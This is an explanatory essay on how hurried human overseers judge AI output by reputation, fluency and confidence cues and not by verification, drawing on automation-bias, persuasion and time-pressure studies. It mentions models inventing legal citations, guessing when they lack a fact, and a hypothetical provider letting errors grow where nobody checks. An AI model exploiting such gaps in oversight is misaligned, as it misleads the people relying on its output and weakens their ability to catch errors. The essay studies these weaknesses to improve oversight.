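# When reputation replaces checking: how hurried people judge the output of AI systems

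## What overseers are asked to do, and what they can use instead of checking

Human oversight of AI output means having a person judge what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it, or before developers use the judgement to train the next system. An *overseer* rates, reviews or approves AI output and can reject it. The dependable way to tell good output from bad is *verification*, which means testing the content itself, for example by running code, opening a source or redoing a calculation. Verification is slow, and many overseers have a queue to get through. They can instead judge by the many hints about quality that come with AI output, such as the name of the company that made the system. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how often people accept a machine's output when they could have checked it, beginning with studies of aircraft cockpits.

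### Who the overseers are and what a check involves

Paid annotators read two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers record these choices as preference data, which they use to train or rank models. Reading two answers about a drug's side effects takes a minute or two. Verifying them means splitting each answer into claims, finding a trustworthy source for each claim, and reading enough of the source to see whether it supports the claim. If each answer makes ten claims, the annotator has to do twenty searches. Leaderboard voters do the same task unpaid. They read two models' answers on a public site and vote for one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models.

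Code reviewers read a proposed change to a program and either approve it or send it back. They can see what the new lines do by reading them, but whether the program still works depends on code that isn't on the screen. To check that, they have to run the program, write a test for an awkward input, and trace the other functions that call the changed one. People who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands or sending messages, now have a similar job. Some agents pause before a risky step and ask a person for permission. The request may be a single line that takes seconds to read, but to work out its consequences, the person has to inspect the files it would change or try the command on a copy, and the next request may come a minute later.

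AI systems mostly give doctors and other professionals advice, such as a suggested diagnosis or a warning about a prescription. If software estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, a pathologist can check the figure only by examining the sample and making her own estimate, which is the work the hospital bought the software to shorten.

### Four stand-ins for a check

Suppose a lawyer has an AI-written summary of a legal case and twenty minutes before a meeting. The summary gets the facts and the ruling right and cites four earlier decisions, but the model invented one of them, complete with party names, a year and a page number. To verify the citations, she would look up each one in a legal database and read the judgment until she knew whether the court held what the summary attributes to it. The lookup alone would expose the invented decision. The reading would take longer,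 but she would need it to catch a real decision cited for something the court never held.

She has four other things to go on.

- A *reputation cue* is information about the source that suggests quality, such as a model name, a maker, a version or a leaderboard rank. The lawyer knows that the summary came from the newest model of a famous company.
- A *track record* is the overseer's own past experience of a system's successes and failures. She has used the tool for thirty summaries and remembers no mistakes.
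- A *surface cue* is a feature of the text that she can see without checking it, such as fluency, length or formatting. All four citations have the correct legal form.
- A *confidence cue* is wording that signals how sure the system is, whether or not it is right. The invented decision follows the phrase "it is well settled that".

These may help her judge the summary as a whole, but they don't help her find the false citation, since the invented one has the same source, format and confident tone as the real ones. The track record she remembers is also weaker evidence than it feels. If she never looked up the citations in the earlier thirty summaries, she remembers only that no one complained.

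Reputation and experience can lead to different levels of trust in an automated aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists them as separate causes of excessive trust and describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues that show the difference. Before using an aid, and so with no track record to judge it by, most participants expected it to do much better than a human assistant. Seeing errors can lower such trust. Yet participants who received an explanation of why the aid might err trusted it more, even though the experimenters had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did.

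### Automation bias: the cockpit studies

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". It distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the lawyer repeats the invented citation in court. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out that a later court overturned the case and the lawyer does not check.

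In a simulator study that Mosier and two co-authors published in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% complied, while 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a later simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

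*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these directives an average of 3.92 times (about 65%).

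Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% without it. A person who relies on a good system can therefore gain on average and still be very vulnerable when it fails. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people can underrate a system and still fail to check it, though students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring did make more errors of both kinds.

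Skitka then tried some obvious fixes with 144 students. Three made no difference to either error: adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside every directive, and instructing students that they must verify. Teaching students about the two errors by name cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

This may not fully carry over to people reading AI output, because the students had several tasks at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, tied complacency to that kind of load. But the review also found complacency among experts and reported that simple practice does not cure it. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation bias in single-task medical work too, such as reading scans. The lawyer's situation is probably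 worse in one way, because she has to leave the page to check the output, while the students could have checked the aid by glancing at another part of the screen.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct output. People are prone to both. Jovchevski and colleagues note research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system err later discount its advice even when it outperforms them.

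A study has to report how often people follow correct output and how often they follow faulty output, because a single score can hide either. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct. One reviewer accepts everything, and another rejects all ten faulty outputs and ten correct ones. Both reach the right verdict 90 times. Their *follow rates*, meaning the share of cases in which people adopt the advice they saw, differ when split by the quality of the advice. The first reviewer follows 100% of both the correct and the faulty output, while the second follows 89% of the correct output and none of the faulty output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that some studies avoid this split and measure only whether a person and AI together do better than the person alone. These two reviewers would score the same on that measure.

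Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that it does not show how the advice changed what people did. They started with 729 search results and kept only 22 papers with objective measures of appropriate reliance, dropping several that had recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

Some experimenters therefore record a first decision, show the advice, then record a final decision. Changing a correct answer to match wrong advice counts as overreliance. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, this method can't reveal reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of tumour-cell share and dropped their own figure for the AI's 67 times. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened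 it in 38. A drawback for studying oversight is that the method forces people to form their own view first, which the lawyer with her summary never does. For tasks like hers, the better test is to plant an error and count how many people find it.

The word "overreliance" can also mislead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that it suggests people miss errors because they trust the system too much, and so invites remedies such as more training, when several mechanisms can lead a person to miss an error. It is safer to use the word only to name the outcome.

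### Why people lean on source and style

Social psychologists described such shortcuts before anyone applied the idea to machines. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, distinguish two ways of judging a message. Systematic processing means working through the content. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength", to an easily noticed cue. People prefer heuristic processing because it takes less effort. They switch to systematic processing when they are less confident in a judgement than they want to be and have the time and knowledge to continue. If they lack either, they tend to rely on cues alone.

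This could explain the lawyer's behaviour. A famous model name raises her confidence before she has opened anything. If she becomes confident enough, she has no reason to look further, and with a meeting in twenty minutes she may stop before she reaches that point.

In the first test of the theory, Chaiken (1980) had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a policy. Students who expected to discuss that policy later responded only to the arguments, while the others responded only to how likeable he was.

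In a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran, participants read a description of a new answering machine from either a respected consumer magazine or a shop's promotional pamphlet. The arguments in it were strong, weak or mixed. When the researchers presented the decision as unimportant, only the source affected participants' judgements. When participants thought their opinion counted, the result depended on the arguments. Clear arguments outweighed the source if the two clashed, and if they agreed, each added to the effect. When the arguments were mixed, participants did think about them, but the source influenced what they thought. This last result is a problem for oversight, because readers can still interpret a text charitably when an AI error in it is hard to see.

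Motivated people were also choosier about cues. In a study by Darke and colleagues, students with a personal stake in an exam policy gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten, while either poll swayed students without a stake. These experiments show how cues shift opinion, but they contained no hidden mistakes, so they don't show how many errors people would miss.

### Does the cue accompany the check or replace it?

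An overseer who sees a respected model name may still open every citation, or she may approve the summary because of the name and open none. The name has replaced checking only in the second case. A rise in approval doesn't show which happened, since a cue can make a judgement more favourable without reducing scrutiny.

To tell them apart, an experimenter would give different people the same output containing the same error and vary only the cue. If the cue replaces checking, people should spend less time on the content (they open fewer sources or run fewer tests) and catch fewer errors. Spending less time is weak evidence by itself, because people might save that time on passages that didn't need checking. Catching fewer errors is also ambiguous without a record of what people looked at, since they may have examined the evidence and explained it away.

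Skitka tried to find out whether people had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and discounted them. In three scenario studies, with about 200 students in all, she showed the computer's recommendation and the conflicting gauge readings side by side and stated how often each source was right. On average, students no longer favored the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. She concluded that people in the flight tasks had failed to look. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scenarios were hypothetical and she did not record where students looked during the flight tasks.

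Later evidence suggests that both happen. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they have seen it and follow the system anyway. Their example of the weak form is a study by Lyell and colleagues of 120 final-year medical students using a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, which the researchers attributed partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the error. Their example of the strong form is Rosbach's pathologists, who changed 38 of their own estimates for the worse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's actual abilities warrant, however unsure of herself the person is. This is their answer to the objection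 that a pathologist is sensible to defer when she is unsure of her own figure and has seen the software do well.

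## When it is reasonable to rely on a reputation

When time is short, even an overseer whose trust in a system is well calibrated has to decide which outputs to leave unchecked. She can reasonably skip the ones least likely to be wrong, and a model's reputation can help her find them. But she also has to consider how much harm an error would do.

### The checking rule

An overseer should check an output when

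*error probability × chance that the check finds the error × loss if the error passes > cost of the check*

A reviewer should check a report when the average loss that checking prevents is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose an undetected error in a routine report costs a firm $500, and a check costs $20 of the reviewer's time and finds 80% of errors. If a model gets 2% of such reports wrong, checking one prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so she should accept it unchecked. If the model gets 10% wrong, checking prevents an average loss of $40, so she should check. The break-even error rate is 5%.

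A reputation helps a reader estimate only the probability of an error, and other cues, such as fluent wording, may also change that estimate. The loss from an error depends on what people will do with the report, and the cost of a check depends on how long it takes. The chance of finding an error depends on the reviewer's method and the kind of error. If the model with a 2% error rate writes a report in which an error would cost $10,000, a check prevents an average loss of $160, eight times the cost of the check, even though the model is as reliable as before.

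When she is short of time rather than money, each check takes time she could have spent on another. She should then rank the outputs by the left-hand side divided by the minutes each check takes, and work down the list until she has to stop.

### Ten checks for forty outputs

Suppose a reviewer has forty outputs and time to check ten. Thirty come from a known model that makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and ten come from an unknown model that makes errors in 10%. A check finds 80% of errors. If she checks the ten from the unknown model, she finds 10 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.8 errors on average. If she picks ten at random, their average error rate is 4%, and she finds 0.32. By using reputation to choose what to check, she finds two and a half times as many errors with the same number of checks.

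It still leaves half the errors in place. On average, the forty outputs contain 1.6 errors and 0.8 get through. The known model accounts for 0.6 of those, because it wrote most of the outputs and she checked none of its work.

Now suppose that an error in five of the known model's outputs would do 20 times the usual damage. Counting an ordinary loss as 1, a single check is worth the following:

| Output | Error probability | Loss if an error passes | Average loss a check prevents |
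| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known model, ordinary | 2% | 1 | 0.016 |
| Unknown model | 10% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Known model, high stakes | 2% | 20 | 0.32 |

If a reviewer with time for ten checks spends five on the known model's high-stakes outputs and five on the unknown model's outputs, the checks prevent an average loss of 5 × 0.32 + 5 × 0.08 = 2.0. If the reviewer sorts by reputation alone, all ten checks go to the unknown model, the high-stakes outputs go unchecked, and the average loss prevented is 0.8. The unknown model errs five times as often, so the reviewer should check an output from the known model first when an error in it would cause more than five times the loss.

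The example has fixed error rates, but a provider that learned which outputs nobody checks might let errors in those outputs increase. The reviewer in the example also knows the error rates, which is rare in practice.

### The reference-class problem

An error rate is a frequency within some class of cases, and every output belongs to many classes. A summary of a recent tax appeal, for example, belongs with the model's other summaries of recent tax appeals, with all its legal summaries, and with everything else it has written. The model may have a different error rate in each class. Past cases in a narrower class resemble the case at hand more closely, but there are fewer of them. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference-class problem.

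Among the forty outputs, the known model's 2% error rate could be an average over 25 plain summaries with a 0.4% error rate and five chart readings with a 10% rate. That mix and a uniform 2% rate both give 0.6 expected errors in thirty outputs. But if the rates do differ this way, the chart readings deserve a check as much as anything from the unknown model, and a reviewer who goes by the average will skip them.

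Public rankings average scores from very different kinds of work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. When it launched the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points but led only three of the nine tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points lower overall but had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex work at a computer's command line. Within one exam, Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly and 58% of the knowledge questions. A model's score also depends on its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, and an overseer who knows the model's name but sees only the finished text may not know which setting produced it.

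A reviewer who checks only the tasks she would find hard herself may miss the ones that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task, using questions written to be easy for people and that some leading model had got wrong. The correlation was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models were among their least accurate at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

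### Rank and guessing

Models differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer when they lack a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

How often a model guesses has little to do with its rank in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October and guessed 11% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both guessed 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, sixth the day before, guessed 4% of the time. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra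 second, with a rate of 59%. This is less surprising given that avoiding wrong guesses carries 5% of the index's weight.

The checking rule uses the probability that an answer the overseer has received is wrong, which is different from the guessing rate. We can calculate this from the firm's other figures, because its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, 12 of every 91 answers it gave were wrong, or 13%. The same arithmetic gives the last column for the other models.

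| Model | Place in the index | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st (November) | 79% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st (27 October) | 65% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (28 October) | 58% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6th (27 October) | 48% | 4% | 4% |

An answer from Opus 5.5 was about five times as likely to be wrong as an answer from Argon, even though Opus 5.5 got more questions right. So an overseer with a mix of factual answers from the two should have focused her checks on those from Opus 5.5, the higher-ranked model. The test leaves out questions that most models get right, so error rates on everyday questions are probably much lower for all four models.

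These figures also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who still judged OpenAI's models by the older figure would have been too suspicious. The next update raised the rate to 59%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, gained two points on the index over its predecessor but lost 14 points on a test of questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. A reviewer who trusted the new version for its higher rank would not have known to look for these omissions, which are hard to notice in a well-written answer.

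### Ceiling and floor

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Kelly and colleagues measured this inconsistency with 544 questions in 136 families, each containing an original question and three close variants. They ran every question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate two probabilities for sixteen tries at a family, four at each question. The ceiling is the probability that at least one try succeeds, and the floor is the probability that all sixteen do.

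The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly and had a ceiling of 100%. Their floors, the scores when every try had to succeed, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences on single tries became large ones at the floor. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind at the floor. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) similarly found that, on questions about scientific images, models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed widely in how consistently they solved them.

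The checking rule should use the single-try figure for a single output. The floor matters to someone who approves a whole process, such as letting a model sort incoming invoices unsupervised for a month. A reputation built on impressive demonstrations reflects the ceiling, which can't help with either decision. The benchmark does exaggerate the problem, because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong while the benchmark was being developed. Part of the gap also arises because sixteen tries give a model sixteen chances to fail.

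### Errors that come together

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 97.8% of single tries and had sixteen successes in a row 92.4% of the time. If its failures had fallen at random, the second figure would have been about 70%. It was higher because the failures were concentrated on a few questions that the model got wrong nearly every time. An overseer who reruns a request and gets the same answer therefore has only weak evidence that the answer is right.

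A model's success on similar questions is not much reassurance. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong or missing answers in 108 tries. The other three questions produced only 11 failures in total. An overseer who had watched a model handle those three would have had no reason to worry about the fourth, and switching to a better-known model would probably not have helped.

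When errors are correlated, a single check can prevent more of them, even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose the known model's thirty outputs all come from one template, and there is a 2% chance that the model misreads it and gets all thirty wrong. The average is still 0.6 errors. But one check now has a 1.6% chance of exposing the fault, and if it does, the reviewer can reject all thirty. That check prevents an average of 0.016 × 30 = 0.48 errors, six times as many as a check on the unknown model. If it finds nothing wrong, a second check on the batch would prevent an average of only about 0.1. So when outputs share a likely cause of failure, she should check at least one of them, however good the model's reputation.

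### Errors that nobody finds

The reviewer who sorts by reputation never opens the known model's work. Suppose an update raises that model's error rate from 2% to 12%. It is now the less reliable of the two, and each batch of thirty contains 3.6 errors on average. She sees none of these errors, however many there are. Meanwhile, she keeps finding errors in the unknown model's outputs, about four in every five batches, so her experience seems to confirm a ranking that is now wrong.

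A user can still learn later about errors she didn't catch, for example when a program crashes or the opposing lawyer looks up a citation. But she is more likely to learn about conspicuous errors this way. A model that makes errors that are hard to notice, such as leaving out a relevant ruling, can therefore keep a better reputation than one that makes the same number of conspicuous ones.

She could use one of her ten checks on a randomly chosen output from the known model. If the model deserves its reputation, she would miss an average of only 0.064 more errors per batch. But she would be slow to notice a decline. At the new error rate of 12%, with one check per batch, she would need about ten batches on average to find the first error. Confirming a good reputation would take even longer. To rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence, she would need about 186 checks in a row without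 finding an error.

The lawyer with thirty clean summaries has weaker evidence than that. Even if she had checked every one perfectly, a tool that gets 9.5% of summaries wrong would still produce thirty correct ones in a row one time in twenty.

### The case for trusting sources

Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another, offers a defence of relying on reputation. Nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking a question through alone, because a layperson who does that will usually reach a worse answer. It is reasonable, for example, for a patient to believe her pathologist.

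Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to this trust. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that we may believe what others tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, partly because people naturally tend to tell the truth. It is unclear what would take the place of that tendency in a language model, which can produce an invented citation as smoothly as a real one. David Hume held that trust in testimony has to rest on experience of how often such reports have proved true. Hume's view fits AI output better, but it brings back the problem of where the experience comes from.

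Alvin Goldman took up this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). A layperson can't judge an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, and a record of such successes gives good grounds for trust. Much AI output never gets such a clear test. An invented citation can sit in a file for years without anyone finding out. Goldman also argued that agreement among experts adds support only to the extent that they reach their views independently, which the 15 models that failed the same question evidently didn't do.

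The economic defence relies on incentives. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe reputations and brand names as private devices that encourage sellers to keep their promises when no third party enforces them. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analysed markets in which buyers can't observe quality before they buy. In these markets, a seller can profit from cutting quality until buyers notice. But high-quality products sell at a premium above their cost, and the prospect of losing that premium along with their reputation deters sellers from doing this.

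A simplified version of the argument shows how much depends on the delay. Suppose a seller makes one sale per period, cutting quality saves *s* per sale, the interest rate per period is *r*, and buyers take *T* periods to notice. Keeping quality up pays only if the premium per sale is at least

*s* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1]

If the saving is $10 and the interest rate is 5%, a premium of 50 cents is enough when buyers notice after one period. If they take twenty periods, the premium has to be about $16.50. If they never notice, no premium is large enough. Shapiro (1982) had already concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag.

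Reputation can help even when buyers are imperfect judges. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where people can't fully judge a product even after using it. High-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this works only if some customers notice the bad products. If an overseer approves a faulty AI summary and never learns of the fault, the error doesn't hurt the system's reputation.

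The economic case is also weaker when a reputation comes from a different product. Rasmusen's paper on umbrella branding, the practice of selling several products under one name, shows that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. The model is abstract, but it is a reason for caution about a new coding agent from a company that built its reputation with a chatbot.

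Both defences therefore work best where many people soon notice errors, as when code won't run, and worst for omissions and false citations. They also depend on somebody checking. One overseer can reasonably rely on others' checks, but if all overseers do so, *T* grows and no checks remain to keep the reputation accurate.

Outside testers can shorten the delay. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they can save money by cutting corners that customers won't easily see. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with the firm's own careful installations of the same six models, and 24 of the services scored measurably lower. One service for GLM-5.3 cut off long answers and scored 7.6% on a set of science questions, against 63.6% for the full version. Customers who had picked GLM-5.3 for its reputation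 would have seen the same model name on both.

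## What a deadline changes

Hurry can make a person who works with an AI system worse at solving the problem herself, less likely to check the system's answers before accepting them, and more likely to turn to the system. Researchers often call all three effects "increased reliance". The drop in checking matters most for oversight. A hurried reviewer who couldn't have written a legal summary herself can still look up its citations, but if she doesn't, she'll miss any that are invented.

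To measure the effect on checking, an experimenter has to plant wrong answers and vary the time.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In such a puzzle, a notebook and a pen might cost $2.20 together, with the notebook costing $2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but then the total would be $2.40. The correct answer is 10 cents. Checking an answer like this takes one addition.

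Each participant solved seven puzzles. Those with AI access had a ChatGPT window in the survey, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

Study 1 had 359 participants and no time limit. The 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238 had the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of their puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, even though they could take as long as they liked. Across all puzzles, including those where they ignored the chatbot, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than the people without it (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were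 wrong.

Study 2 had 485 participants, 228 of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which measured how well they did alone.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Follow rate, correct advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
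| Follow rate, faulty advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit clearly made people worse at solving puzzles alone. It didn't make them consult the chatbot more, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as before.

The fall in the follow rate for correct advice is harder to explain. It may be due to people running out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer. Opening a chat, typing a question, reading the reply and entering an answer can take most of the 30 seconds. If a timeout also counted as not following the advice, both follow rates under the limit are too low, and hurried people may have accepted more wrong answers than the table shows. Part of the drop in unaided accuracy probably also comes from missing answers rather than worse reasoning.

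Shaw and Nave report more "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, under time pressure. In an analysis that pooled all three studies, the odds of surrender were about three times as high with a time limit, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 9.88. These odds compare people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. The share in the second group fell from about 18% to 6%, while the share who rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. The share who followed the wrong answer rose by only about four points, to 80%. Most of the change therefore came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but couldn't find the right one in time, which is a loss of ability more than a loss of scrutiny.

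Using the chatbot could still be a sensible choice for a hurried person. Under the time limit, people who used it at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 32.6% for people working alone. On those figures, the chatbot was worth using if it was right more than about 35% of the time, compared with about 44% without the limit. These thresholds are rough because people who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who didn't. They also apply only to someone who has to produce answers. An overseer has to notice when the system is wrong, and these frequent users did worst in those cases.

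### Advice that is already on the screen

An earlier experiment did find that people in a hurry accept more wrong advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked people online to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. In the second of its two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw the time remaining and a 60-second countdown for each patient, which they could overrun. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

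When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people gave the same inferior or wrong answer as the AI in 41% of cases without timers and 59% with them. When they had to answer first and saw the recommendation afterwards, timers raised the figure only from 36% to 44%. Timers also lowered the average score of people who had no AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. The best medicine earned 1 point and an inferior one 0.5.

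Two differences may explain why the timers had a larger effect here than in the puzzle study. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking for advice, while the alien doctors had it in front of them from the start. The puzzle-solvers also accepted three quarters of the wrong answers they saw even without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. Most overseers are more like the alien doctors, because they see the output before they have formed a view of their own.

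The effect of a deadline seems to depend a lot on whether a person already has an answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, saw the AI's recommendation and then had limited time to reconsider. Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on the AI. People in a hurry may do whatever is quickest, which is to keep their own answer if they have one and take the AI's if they don't.

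Average scores can hide the increase in accepted errors. With the recommendation shown at the start, the timers lowered the average score only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the time per patient dropped from 76 seconds to 41. At that pace, participants could treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes instead of 16. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first suits hurried users, because the other kinds of help took longer and were no more accurate. That is fair if each patient counts the same, but over those 20 minutes the hurried participants would also lose about twice as many points to poor prescriptions (roughly 7.6 instead of 3.6). The faster method is worse if a bad prescription does much more harm than a good one does good.

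Part of the rise may also reflect incomplete checking. Participants could easily confirm that an inferior medicine would work, but finding a better one took more effort. Some may have tested the AI's suggestion, found that it worked and stopped there. The measure counts them together with people who tested nothing.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's advice came first, they accepted 51% of its poor answers without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could be chance. The difference was probably small because people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was gone. A reviewer might also keep hurrying after a rush ends, although the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes.

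### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to each estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue samples. The experts first worked without help, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. The AI's wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. This figure understates how often experts gave way to wrong advice that they could have resisted, because the 280 cases include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. On the other hand, some experts might have changed their answers after two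 weeks even without an AI, and no group repeated the task alone to show how many.

The countdown seemed to make these errors larger. In the overturned cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, this gap could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that experts gave the AI's advice more weight when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This change is modest, since if an expert's own estimate was 30% and the AI's was 50%, the extra weight would move her final answer by about one percentage point. In the overturned cases, the weight rose from 0.58 to 0.65, according to the team's first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under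 Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

Giving more weight to the AI was partly reasonable, since the experts were less accurate alone when hurried. With the countdown, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone and from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they used the AI. The result may not apply to a busy hospital, where the pressure comes from a backlog of cases and a pathologist can choose to spend longer on a difficult one. Younger staff might also rely on the AI more than the participants did, since over half of the participants had more than 15 years in the field and more experienced experts gave the AI less weight.

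### Rushing with time to spare

A time limit can change behaviour even when people have enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, so participants had little skill to rely on. They judged each review, saw an AI's verdict, and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but for eight of the 24 reviews, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to get it.

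Participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 seconds with one, though they could have used the other ten seconds without penalty. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

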